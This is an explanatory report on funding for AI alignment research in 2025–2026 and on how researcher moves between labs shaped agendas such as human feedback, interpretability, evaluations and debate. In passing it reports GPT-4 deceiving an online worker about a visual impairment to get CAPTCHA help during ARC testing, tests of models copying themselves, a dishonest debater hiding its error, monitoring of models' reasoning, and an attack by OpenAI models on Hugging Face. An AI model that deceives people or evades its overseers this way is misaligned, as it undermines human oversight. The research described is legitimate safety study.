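Companies, donors and governments pay for alignment research, but only donors publish enough to estimate a yearly total. Most figures also cover related work such as security, governance and training, because few budgets list alignment separately.

No frontier lab has said how much it spends on alignment research, and Anthropic has disclosed only the share of its research computing that goes to safety. Multiplying the low and high counts of safety staff at the largest labs (85 and 373) by advertised salaries of $295,000 to $500,000 gives a crude payroll estimate of $25 million to $187 million a year. This excludes stock and computing, which may well cost more than the salaries.

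### What donors give

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest donor. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises other wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, pays for academic research. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, many to individuals, until it closed in August 2026 and the Transformative AI Fund took its place.

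Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each funder gives to AI safety. Manifund runs a website where donors pay for projects, so it is also one of the funders in the table.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Staff (FTEs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
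| Macroscopic (Swiss nonprofit) | 30 | 100 | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation (Britain and Sweden) | not known | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons (started July 2026) | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Manifund, BlueDot Impact and the GTR AI Safety Fund | 6 | 29 | 5 |
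| Total | about 566 | about 1,850 | 140 |

People in the field often say that Coefficient supplies well over half of the philanthropic money. By these figures, it supplied 72% in 2025 and will supply 54% in 2026, or 62% if the OpenAI Foundation doesn't make its expected grants. The totals count some money twice because funders give to one another. Some entries are also high estimates. Longview has removed its $200 million target from its website, and Macroscopic's $100 million covers all its causes, including animal welfare.

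Dependence on one couple differs slightly from dependence on one organisation. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round. But Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organisation raised more than $200 million from other donors in 2025, though this was for all its causes. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that he did not expect Coefficient to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

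Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025.

These are commitments, and grantees receive some of the money later. Redwood Research's grant of more than $70 million covers two years, and Epoch AI's $68 million grant covers three. The organisations will therefore spend much less than $1 billion in 2026.

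Coefficient's public database is no substitute, because it leaves out some of the largest grants. It omits Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. By mid-October the database listed only $287 million for 2026 under the two relevant funds.

Manifund also runs Trace, a database of $3.5 billion in grants going back to 2007. *Announcing Trace* explains that the database includes rough estimates where funders publish nothing, and that some of the grants went to other causes, such as animal welfare. Trace lists an estimated total of $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund but itemises only 9% of it. Yearly totals from the database would therefore look far more exact than they are.

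### How a grant is sought and judged

Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research and contacts, but it also runs open calls. One of these, *Request for Proposals*, covered AI governance. Applicants sent an expression of interest by January 2026, and grants were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Since September 2026, would-be founders have been able to apply through Project Tailwind, which offers from $200,000 for a first attempt to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to expand. After a Coefficient grantmaker investigates a proposal, a typical grant needs active approval from only one other person.

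The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) allocates money through an unusual method called the S-process. An applicant usually needs a Speculation Grant, a faster award from one of about 40 people who each control $400,000 to $500,000. This award guarantees that a panel of Recommenders will consider the application in the next main round. Each Recommender gives every application a "marginal value function", which shows how much good each additional dollar would do (SFF, 2023). An algorithm then cycles through the Recommenders, assigning money according to their functions.

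Suppose a Recommender thinks that a small group could use its first $100,000 very well but would gain little from a second, while a large laboratory could use all of $500,000 moderately well. The algorithm would assign this Recommender's money to the small group until the group had $100,000, then to the laboratory. If another Recommender had already covered the small group's needs, the money would go straight to the laboratory. A project can therefore get funding because one Recommender values it highly, even if the others don't, although the donors make the final decision.

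The method is slow, and its results are hard to predict. Applications for the main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. SFF had expected to spend $2 million to $4 million on its "Freedom" track, one of three in the round, but recommended $31 million.

Academics mostly apply to fixed calls for proposals. Ohio State's *Event Recap* describes one from Schmidt Sciences that offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and steer deceptive behaviour in language models. Schmidt closed three such calls between May and August 2026. It had planned to decide on two of them in the summer, but by November it had announced no winners for any of the three.

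Individuals and very small groups have had the hardest time getting funded. The Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year until 2024 but only 20 in 2025. Its departing managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to policy. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a new application platform, says big funders take months to pay for a project. The platform's first round gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants, about $30,000 each on average. Its reviewers had endorsed 91 projects, so at least 58 of those got nothing.

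BlueDot, the training organisation, has filled part of this gap. By November 2026 it had made 1,181 "rapid" grants averaging about $3,000, with decisions in five days on average, and 95 career transition grants averaging about $59,000.

Small grants occasionally lead to something much bigger. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) reports that four people gave $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund was raising money when it published this, and it chose the example for its success.

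### Too few grantmakers

Julian Hazell, who heads AI strategy at the Astralis Foundation and used to make grants at Coefficient, estimated in 2026 that 30 to 60 grantmakers worked on AI safety worldwide. Manifund's count of 140 staff is higher because it includes people in operations and communications. But Manifund also puts 43 of Coefficient's grant staff on AI teams, which would leave at most 17 grantmakers at all other funders under Hazell's estimate. The true number is now probably above 60 unless Hazell counted only people who personally investigate grants.

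Whichever count is right, each person is responsible for a lot of money. If Coefficient commits $1 billion in 2026, its 43 staff will average $23 million each. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund expects to give away $40 million with about one full-time employee.

Coefficient calls staff time the main limit on its work. In September it said it was hiring aggressively, yet its careers page listed no open roles a month later. It particularly wants experienced people who can set strategy and build programmes, but research organisations need them too. When a senior researcher becomes a grantmaker, fewer people are left to supervise juniors, so funders often hire someone young and let them learn on the job. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in about a year, but new staff take up experienced colleagues' time, which limits how much funders can expand.

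The shortage has led Coefficient to decide faster. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. This speed helps applicants but leaves less time to notice a bad plan. The shortage also favours big organisations, because investigating a $20 million grant takes far less than a hundred times as long as investigating a $200,000 one.

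More funders don't always mean more independent opinions, because some people work with more than one funder. An applicant may therefore be judged by the same person twice. JueYan Zhang runs the Tactical Opportunities Fund and advises Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists Nate Soares and Zvi Mowshowitz as Recommenders that year, and both now evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons. Lowe Lundin, who heads the Transformative AI Fund, also evaluates applications there.

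### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The field has already abruptly lost one major donor, the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and some of his colleagues launched the fund in February 2022. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes concerned with the long-term future. By the autumn it had committed about $160 million.

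FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. People who had left a job or hired staff because of a promised grant no longer had funding.

Recipients who had already been paid could also lose the money, because FTX's creditors could try to reclaim it. The Alignment Research Center decided to return $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, later agreed to repay about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

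Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost their funding to apply to it. But it also raised its standards for new grants because the field now had less money. SFF gave $33 million in 2023. No public record shows how many of the lost grants other donors replaced, and some projects certainly shrank or never started.

A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. FTX's collapse removed Open Philanthropy's largest rival, and three years later, in 2025, Coefficient still supplied about 70% of the money for AI safety. KSL reports that Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, but the 2025 figures don't show this for AI safety.

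Some organisations have reduced their risk by raising money from several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among the supporters of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. If one of them left, FAR.AI would have to cut back but could probably survive, while many smaller groups could not survive losing a funder. Coefficient's donors are far less likely than Bankman-Fried to lose everything through fraud, but they could still change their minds about what to support.

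### Government money

Britain has the most visible programme. The government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, though that figure is a poor guide to the institute's current annual budget. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which gives outside researchers grants from a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Other backers of the fund include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. None of them has published its contribution, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fund is public money.

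ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, has a separate multi-year, £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It aims to produce mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave.

The US military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) jointly run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its second round offers about $1.5 million per project for one year. An earlier NSF programme on safe machine learning, announced in 2023, was worth $20 million, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy. In 2024, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute.

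These sums can't be added up to a yearly world total, because they cover different periods and an institute's budget also pays for work on misuse. Science agencies also support a lot of research on reliable machine learning that may count as alignment, depending on the definition. The named programmes are much smaller than Coefficient's giving in 2026, but that comparison leaves out whatever governments spend under other headings.

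Companies sometimes contribute computing instead of cash. In October 2026 Nvidia promised $250 million worth of computing over five years to British researchers working on the safety and security of AI agents. Researchers can't pay salaries with it, and it probably costs Nvidia less than the stated value.

### Promises from Anthropic and OpenAI

The next large donors may be people who became rich by building AI. Anthropic's staff and founders had already promised to give away part of the wealth they acquired when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes 2026) describes three promises. The table values all of them at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November.

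| Promise | Approximate value | Obstacles to payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund (846.8 million shares) | $74 billion | Anthropic has announced no timetable |
| Shares pledged by staff, with the company's match | $70 billion | Most holders can't sell for up to 180 days |
| 80% of the seven founders' shares | $118 billion | Not legally binding, and the founders can't sell for up to a year |

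About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. For each share an employee pledges, the company adds three if the employee joined early and one if they joined more recently. Many pledged shares will go into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors can recommend grants later, with no legal deadline for emptying them. The founders' pledges are weaker still, as Anthropic's prospectus describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

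The values also depend on a volatile share. Every dollar on the price adds about $1.6 billion to the first two promises combined.

If 1% of those two promises went to alignment research, that would be about $1.4 billion, more than the minimum Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. But Anthropic has not said what share, if any, will go to alignment research, and its staff have shown interest in global health and animal welfare as well as AI. The company's recent gifts were not grants for alignment research. It gave $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps nonprofits use AI, and $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

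The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is further along but equally hard to assess. At the end of 2025 it held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of that amount, and Manifund counts none of that giving as AI safety funding.

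Its giving has since sped up. TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, a Chinese news item from December 2026, reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million. These totals include grants for medicine and community projects. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI as well as the safety of models. By 1 November it had not published a list of those grants. The $250 million in Manifund's table for 2026 is therefore a guess about a programme whose grants had not been made public.

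The OpenAI Foundation says its model safety work will support independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Testers who accept its money will have a funder whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

Coefficient is preparing for new donors by expanding promising organisations now, so that they can use more money later, since hiring and planning take time. This makes sense if the donations arrive, but if they come late or go to other causes, the field will have several much larger organisations with the same few donors to support them.

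### Do funders steer the research?

Funders influence research topics most openly when they publish a list of them. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call offered roughly $40 million for technical work in 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki (2026). The year before, 68% of its recorded technical grants, which came to $28 million, had gone to evaluations and benchmarks. This probably encouraged people to build tests. But researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey also rated evaluations among the most promising work, so the funder may have followed opinion in the field as much as it led it.

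A list can also draw attention to a neglected topic. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers up to mid-2024 on the safety of interacting AI systems. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and two other funders offered up to $10 million for research on this. Nobody seems to have checked whether winners of such calls change their subject or describe their existing work in the funder's terms.

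When one donor provides more than half the money, its refusal can end a line of research unless someone like Tallinn funds it. In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, stopped supporting several subjects, including the possible moral status of digital minds. Moskovitz explained that controversial grants took up his attention and hurt his reputation, on top of the money he spent. Coefficient still avoids some whole categories of project and says it will turn down even good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets, which would be a fair policy for a donor with many competitors.

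SFF had its own dispute in 2026, the year Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder. Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of the company that runs SFF's rounds, admitted that the company had not forwarded some applications that evaluators wanted to fund. The company said it did not want to work with people who advocate violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. It then consulted nine outside organisations on 30 to 35 disputed grants. It first said they could veto a grant, but later corrected this to say their advice was not binding. One of the nine, FAR.AI, receives SFF money itself.

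In October SFF also withdrew a recommended grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It attributed the decision to his public statements, which it called "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", and not to his research. The case shows how much discretion a private donor has, but it is poor evidence that SFF favours particular research topics.

The most serious conflict of interest is that some of the largest donors have owned part of a lab. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Nonprofits they support study Anthropic and its competitors, and Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. A grantee might hesitate to criticise a company that made its donor richer, or find it easier to criticise that company's rival. Some people in the field say they have felt such pressure, but their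 complaints are anecdotal.

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to a spokesperson cited by KSL. In October 2026, Coefficient adopted a stricter rule for new investments. When it or Good Ventures invests in an AI or biosecurity company, they will by default donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that neither has a financial interest in the policies Coefficient pays people to work on. The rule removes the most obvious motive for bias, but it doesn't address older friendships and loyalties. Astralis avoids the problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

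Tallinn defends investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. He argues that well-known AI founders can raise money without him, that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares would be worth most. He concedes that critics have a fair point and says he considered not investing in Anthropic because investing would signal approval. His argument leaves open how freely a nonprofit that depends on money from these investments can criticise Anthropic.

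## Leadership moves and what happened to research agendas

Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution backs both a research subject and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on debate between AI systems at four employers since 2018. A lab that loses a leader like Irving also loses a line of research if the leader's agenda moves too, but such departures matter much less than the news coverage suggests if the work continues without them.

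One way to tell whether a leadership move changed a research agenda is to compare what the old and new employers published and hired for before and after the move. It also helps to look at an employer the move didn't affect. If researchers there took up the same subject at about the same time, the field was probably already moving toward it.

This method has weaknesses. Papers appear months after the work, so a lab can keep publishing a leader's projects after the leader has left. Labs also keep some research secret, so a gap in publications doesn't prove that the work stopped. There are few job advertisements from the earlier years to compare, so most of the evidence comes from papers.

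### OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with his sister Daniela and several other researchers. Fortune (2025) reports that they left partly because they were concerned that OpenAI was putting commercial success ahead of safety. They founded Anthropic the next year. All seven of its co-founders had worked at OpenAI, often in senior jobs, according to Vox.

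Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of Anthropic, told Vox in 2023 that the main obstacle to safety research was the lack of opportunities to experiment on frontier models. This explains why the founders started a company that could train such models, although a small research institute would have been far cheaper. They therefore needed people who could build large models as well as people who studied safety.

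The departures could have ended two lines of safety research at OpenAI. The first was learning from human feedback. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly asking people which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. OpenAI used the same idea to train a summarising model in 2020.

This work continued at both companies. OpenAI hired Jan Leike from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead alignment. In March 2022, it published a paper on InstructGPT, a model that learned from human feedback to follow instructions. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's, even when the InstructGPT version was more than 100 times smaller. The paper's 20 authors included Amanda Askell, who had already moved to Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who had also left OpenAI.

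A month later, Anthropic published its own paper on using human feedback to train a helpful and harmless assistant. DeepMind followed in September with Sparrow, a chatbot that learned from people's preferences and a set of written rules. Leike had left DeepMind, and the company had no part in founding Anthropic, yet it reached a similar point within six months of the other two. Human feedback would therefore almost certainly have become a standard method without the split.

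The split may have made more difference to what Anthropic did next. In December 2022 Anthropic's researchers introduced "constitutional AI", in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles. A model, rather than people, then judges which answers are less harmful. Sparrow had already used written rules, so Anthropic's main contribution was to replace much of the human judging.

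OpenAI kept less of the second line of research, interpretability. Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's co-founders, had led a group at OpenAI that studied image models. In 2020 the group showed how a model could combine detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies into a detector for cars. In March 2021 OpenAI published one more major paper from the group, about neurons that responded to the same idea in photographs, drawings and written words.

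After that, OpenAI published little of this kind for about two years. Olah's new team at Anthropic moved from image models to language models, and in December 2021 it published a mathematical account of how very small language models work. OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2023 with a paper in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2. Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, former colleagues of Olah who had stayed at OpenAI, helped write the paper.

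The timing, the people and the methods all suggest that the centre of this research moved to Anthropic with Olah. The gap might have had other causes, though. OpenAI was turning GPT-3 into a product during those years, and Olah's group was small enough for a change of priorities to end it.

In autumn 2023, Anthropic and an outside group of researchers each published a way of splitting a language model's tangled activity into recognisable features. Other researchers would probably have found such a method eventually. But the outside group was building on Anthropic's earlier work, so its success doesn't show that the subject would have developed as quickly without that work.

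### Christiano, the Alignment Research Center and METR

Paul Christiano, who had led much of OpenAI's work on human feedback, left in January 2021, within weeks of Amodei. Instead of joining Anthropic, he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on problems that might remain after RLHF had succeeded.

ARC's first major report, in December 2021, was about getting a model to reveal what it knows. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, a person looking at the screen still sees a diamond, but the AI may have worked out what happened. The person would like to train a second system, a "reporter", to answer questions using the AI's knowledge.

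In training, a reporter that predicts whether a person watching the screen would believe the diamond is there can do as well as one that reports whether it is actually there. The two agree on every case that people can check, so rewarding correct answers to those cases can't ensure that training produces the honest reporter.

No other employer had a comparable programme, and it is hard to see who would have started one in 2021 if Christiano hadn't. His programme needed little computing power and no access to a lab's models, so he could take the work with him. It also influenced people elsewhere. Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, took up the same problem experimentally in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, which Burns lists as a 2023 conference paper. The method uses no human labels of which statements are true. It searches inside a model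 for a direction that classifies a statement and its opposite consistently, so that if one is probably true, the other is probably false.

Beth Barnes, who had also worked at OpenAI, started ARC's second line of work in 2022. Her group tested whether models could do dangerous things on their own, such as copying themselves to another computer and earning money to keep running. It tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release and reported the results in March 2023. In one test, GPT-4 told an online worker that it had a visual impairment to get help with a CAPTCHA. The group concluded that the versions it tested could not yet copy themselves and keep running on their own.

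The evaluations group separated from ARC in late 2023 and became METR, with Barnes in charge. By then it had little in common with the rest of ARC, which did mathematics, while the evaluations group needed engineers, model access and agreements with companies. METR later changed its main question, and in March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, a measure that doesn't depend on one particular danger.

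If Barnes's group hadn't tested models for dangerous abilities, somebody else probably would have soon afterwards. DeepMind's researchers published a plan for such tests in May 2023, though Christiano helped write it, so it wasn't independent of ARC. OpenAI and the British government both set up testing teams that autumn. But without Barnes's group, the first serious tests might have come from the labs, and outside evaluators might have found it harder to get access to models before release.

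In April 2024 the US government appointed Christiano head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. He gave up a seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to choose some of the company's directors. Vox had listed him as joining the trust in 2023.

Over the following months, the institute's best-known technical work was testing Anthropic and OpenAI models jointly with its British counterpart. This was much closer to METR's work than to the theory Christiano had been doing at ARC. The US government had announced the institute's testing role five months before he arrived, so the institute would have run some tests without him, though he may have improved them.

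ARC's theoretical work continued under Jacob Hilton. In May 2025, UK AISI's alignment team included several of ARC's open problems in a list of questions it wanted researchers to solve. A year later, Resolution described ARC as an excellent institution that was expanding. Christiano had taken his agenda with him when he left OpenAI, but he left it at ARC when he went into government because by then other people could continue it.

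### Leike, Sutskever and the supervision of stronger models

The Superalignment team at OpenAI wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Its first paper tested a substitute for this problem. In a talk on the paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns (2023), then a researcher on the team, introduced it as a new direction for solving alignment.

The experiment let a weak model play the part of the human supervisor:

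1. Researchers train a small model on correct answers to a task.
2. The small model labels new examples, making some mistakes.
3. Researchers train a much larger model on those imperfect labels.
4. They compare the larger model with one that learned from correct answers.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

Share recovered = (weakly supervised model − weak supervisor) ÷ (fully supervised model − weak supervisor)

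Suppose the small model gets 60% of the answers right, the fully supervised large model gets 90%, and the large model that learned from the small one gets 75%. The large model that learned from the small one has recovered half of the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. It recovered almost 80% when the researchers encouraged it to favor its own confident answers over the supervisor's. It did much worse at learning which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to the real problem.

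Leike and Ilya Sutskever resigned in May 2024. Leike joined Anthropic before the end of the month and said his new team would work on weak-to-strong generalisation, scalable oversight (finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check) and automated alignment research. This agenda was almost exactly the Superalignment plan.

Burns lists 12 authors for the weak-to-strong paper, and at least three of them (Burns, Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner) later worked at Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, Burns joined in December 2024. In June 2025, Burns and Leike co-wrote a paper with others on training a model without human labels. The method searches for a set of answers in which the model could predict each answer from the others, then trains the model on that set. This combines Burns's idea from Berkeley with the Superalignment team's question, so researchers had now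 pursued the agenda at a university and two labs.

Other authors stayed at OpenAI, including Bowen Baker and Leo Gao. In summer 2024 OpenAI published papers on models that find mistakes in code and on training models to give explanations that weaker ones can check. Leike was an author of both although he had already left, so a lab's publications can make a researcher appear to be there months after leaving. A March 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues is better evidence that OpenAI was still studying how a weaker system could supervise a stronger one. It showed that GPT-4o could usefully monitor the written reasoning of a more capable model. But the method was different, and OpenAI had no large team devoted to the problem.

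Anthropic might well have done similar work without Leike. Its researchers had published an experiment on scalable oversight in 2022, when Leike was still at OpenAI. People who used an unreliable chatbot to help answer difficult questions did better than either the chatbot alone or people without it.

Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because Leike neither left nor joined it in 2024. In July 2024 its researchers published a large study of weak models judging debates between strong ones. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists teams there for both "amplified oversight" and automated alignment research. Work on supervising stronger models therefore continued at all three labs, but OpenAI lost the single team that had combined the parts into one plan, along with several of the people who knew that plan best.

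In June 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build a safe superintelligent system as its only product and to sell nothing before then. It raised $1 billion that September with very few staff. It published no research in its first year, so outsiders can't tell whether Sutskever continued the Superalignment work. If he did, the rest of the field has gained little, because other researchers can't use or test unpublished methods.

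The Superalignment team's research agenda also spread through grants. In late 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in "fast grants" for outside researchers. According to a note on Burns's talk, OpenAI later added more than $2 million originally meant for prizes. University researchers could therefore continue working on these questions whatever happened to the team.

### Irving from DeepMind to government, and out again

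Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, so training would reward honesty.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a serious flaw in the plan. UK AISI explains that a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument so complicated that an honest one would need exponentially longer to find the mistake. If each added step doubled the time needed to refute the argument, 30 extra steps would multiply that time by about a billion.

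Irving moved to DeepMind and, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, led its Scalable Alignment Team. He left in December 2023 for the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI). AISI's chair announced the appointment in February 2024 (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*), and Irving started in April. When the appointment was announced, AISI had 23 technical researchers and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

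Irving writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he joined because safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and because very few senior researchers did technical work close to government policy. He was also uneasy that safety research at labs tends to speed up AI. In his later *Reflections on AISI*, he says he thought joining meant setting technical safety research aside, because he believed most of it was best done inside a lab.

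Irving kept doing research after he joined the institute, where the technical staff mostly tested models and their safeguards when he started. Before joining, he had asked what he would work on if others were already doing the tests. Someone asked for his ideas, and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He soon spent most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

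By May 2025 the institute had an Alignment Team whose first priority was debate. UK AISI lists posts on the debate method, human mistakes in judging and ways to stop a model from exploiting freedom in its instructions. A companion paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), traces the idea back to Irving's 2018 work. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims:

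- Training taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- The systems behave in much the same way after release.
- Giving correct answers most of the time is enough for safety.

The last claim may be the hardest. A capable and dishonest system that gives a wrong answer only once in a million cases might still be unsafe, because its errors might not be random. It might deliberately make its one error in the case that matters most. UK AISI therefore wanted mathematical guarantees for the training method, and experiments to check that real systems meet the assumptions behind them.

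The team also tried to get others to work on such gaps. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that its first round gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, with individual grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's contribution at $7.5 million. A government body was now bringing Irving's questions to mathematicians and computer scientists who had never worked for a lab.

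Work on debate continued at DeepMind. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who had worked on the theory with Irving there, stayed and kept publishing with him. In 2025 they and a third author proposed a version of debate meant to deal with the tangled arguments. One system breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second system doesn't have to find the hidden error if its estimates are good enough that the first can't exploit them.

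The agenda had therefore split between two employers whose researchers still worked together. DeepMind would have had a programme on scalable oversight whether Irving stayed or left. The British institute was growing fast and would have started new teams anyway, but probably none would have concentrated on the theory of debate under a different research director.

In 2026 Irving left the institute for family reasons, moved back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and started a nonprofit. It launched in June as Sequent (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 461*) and later became Resolution. His co-founders included Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from the institute's Alignment Team, and several people from Timaeus. More researchers from the Alignment Team joined them.

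Resolution's research plan continues the institute's 2025 agenda. Debate can be safe in theory if the safe strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its strategy, but this doesn't help if ordinary training never reaches it. The agenda had already named singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn, as a way to study this gap. Timaeus specialises in that theory, so Resolution combines research on debate and on how training behaves in one organisation.

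Coefficient confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after the first conversation. According to Resolution, $108 million of the $160 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs. The certain part alone is far more than the Alignment Project awarded to all its grantees combined, so the move brought the agenda much more money.

UK AISI is still studying alignment, but there are signs that its programme has changed. It says it is unlikely to run a similar fund in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grant programmes. One possible cause is the departure of the people who managed the first round. Another is the arrival of a new director, Henry de Zoete, who replaced an interim director in August (UKTN, 2026). The institute may also have spent the money and want to see results before raising more.

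In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving calls his earlier opinion that most safety research belongs in a lab "a bad take". Some projects need access to a frontier model's internals or a full-scale training run, and people who work at a lab can easily come to think that only these projects are important.

### Two moves in 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness team had several heads in a short time. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over from Aleksander Mądry in July 2024 and stepped down in spring 2025 to become an intern at OpenAI, as Obsolete reported. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised the post with a base salary of up to $555,000. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from a safety team at Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*).

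Sam Altman called Scandinaro the best candidate he had met anywhere and promised changes across the whole company. But Scandinaro had been at Anthropic for only about nine months. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reports that he had previously been a product manager at Google DeepMind for more than two and a half years, working on artificial training data for Gemini. He knew how two rivals operated but had no well-known research agenda of his own.

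OpenAI had already set Scandinaro's agenda in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. It published the framework just after Quiñonero Candela stepped down, so the programme didn't depend on one person staying in the job. Scandinaro held the post for about five months before moving to work on self-improving AI, one of the dangers in the framework.

There is no sign that his arrival brought Anthropic's methods to OpenAI or that Anthropic changed course after he left. Any effect would be hard to separate from the other changes that summer. Axios reports that Heidecke and Achiam left OpenAI, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. The attack on Hugging Face also gave OpenAI a strong reason to change its safety work, whoever was in charge of Preparedness.

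In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration had created in 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute. He had a research agenda but no time to pursue it there. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had only just realised he had worked at the company.

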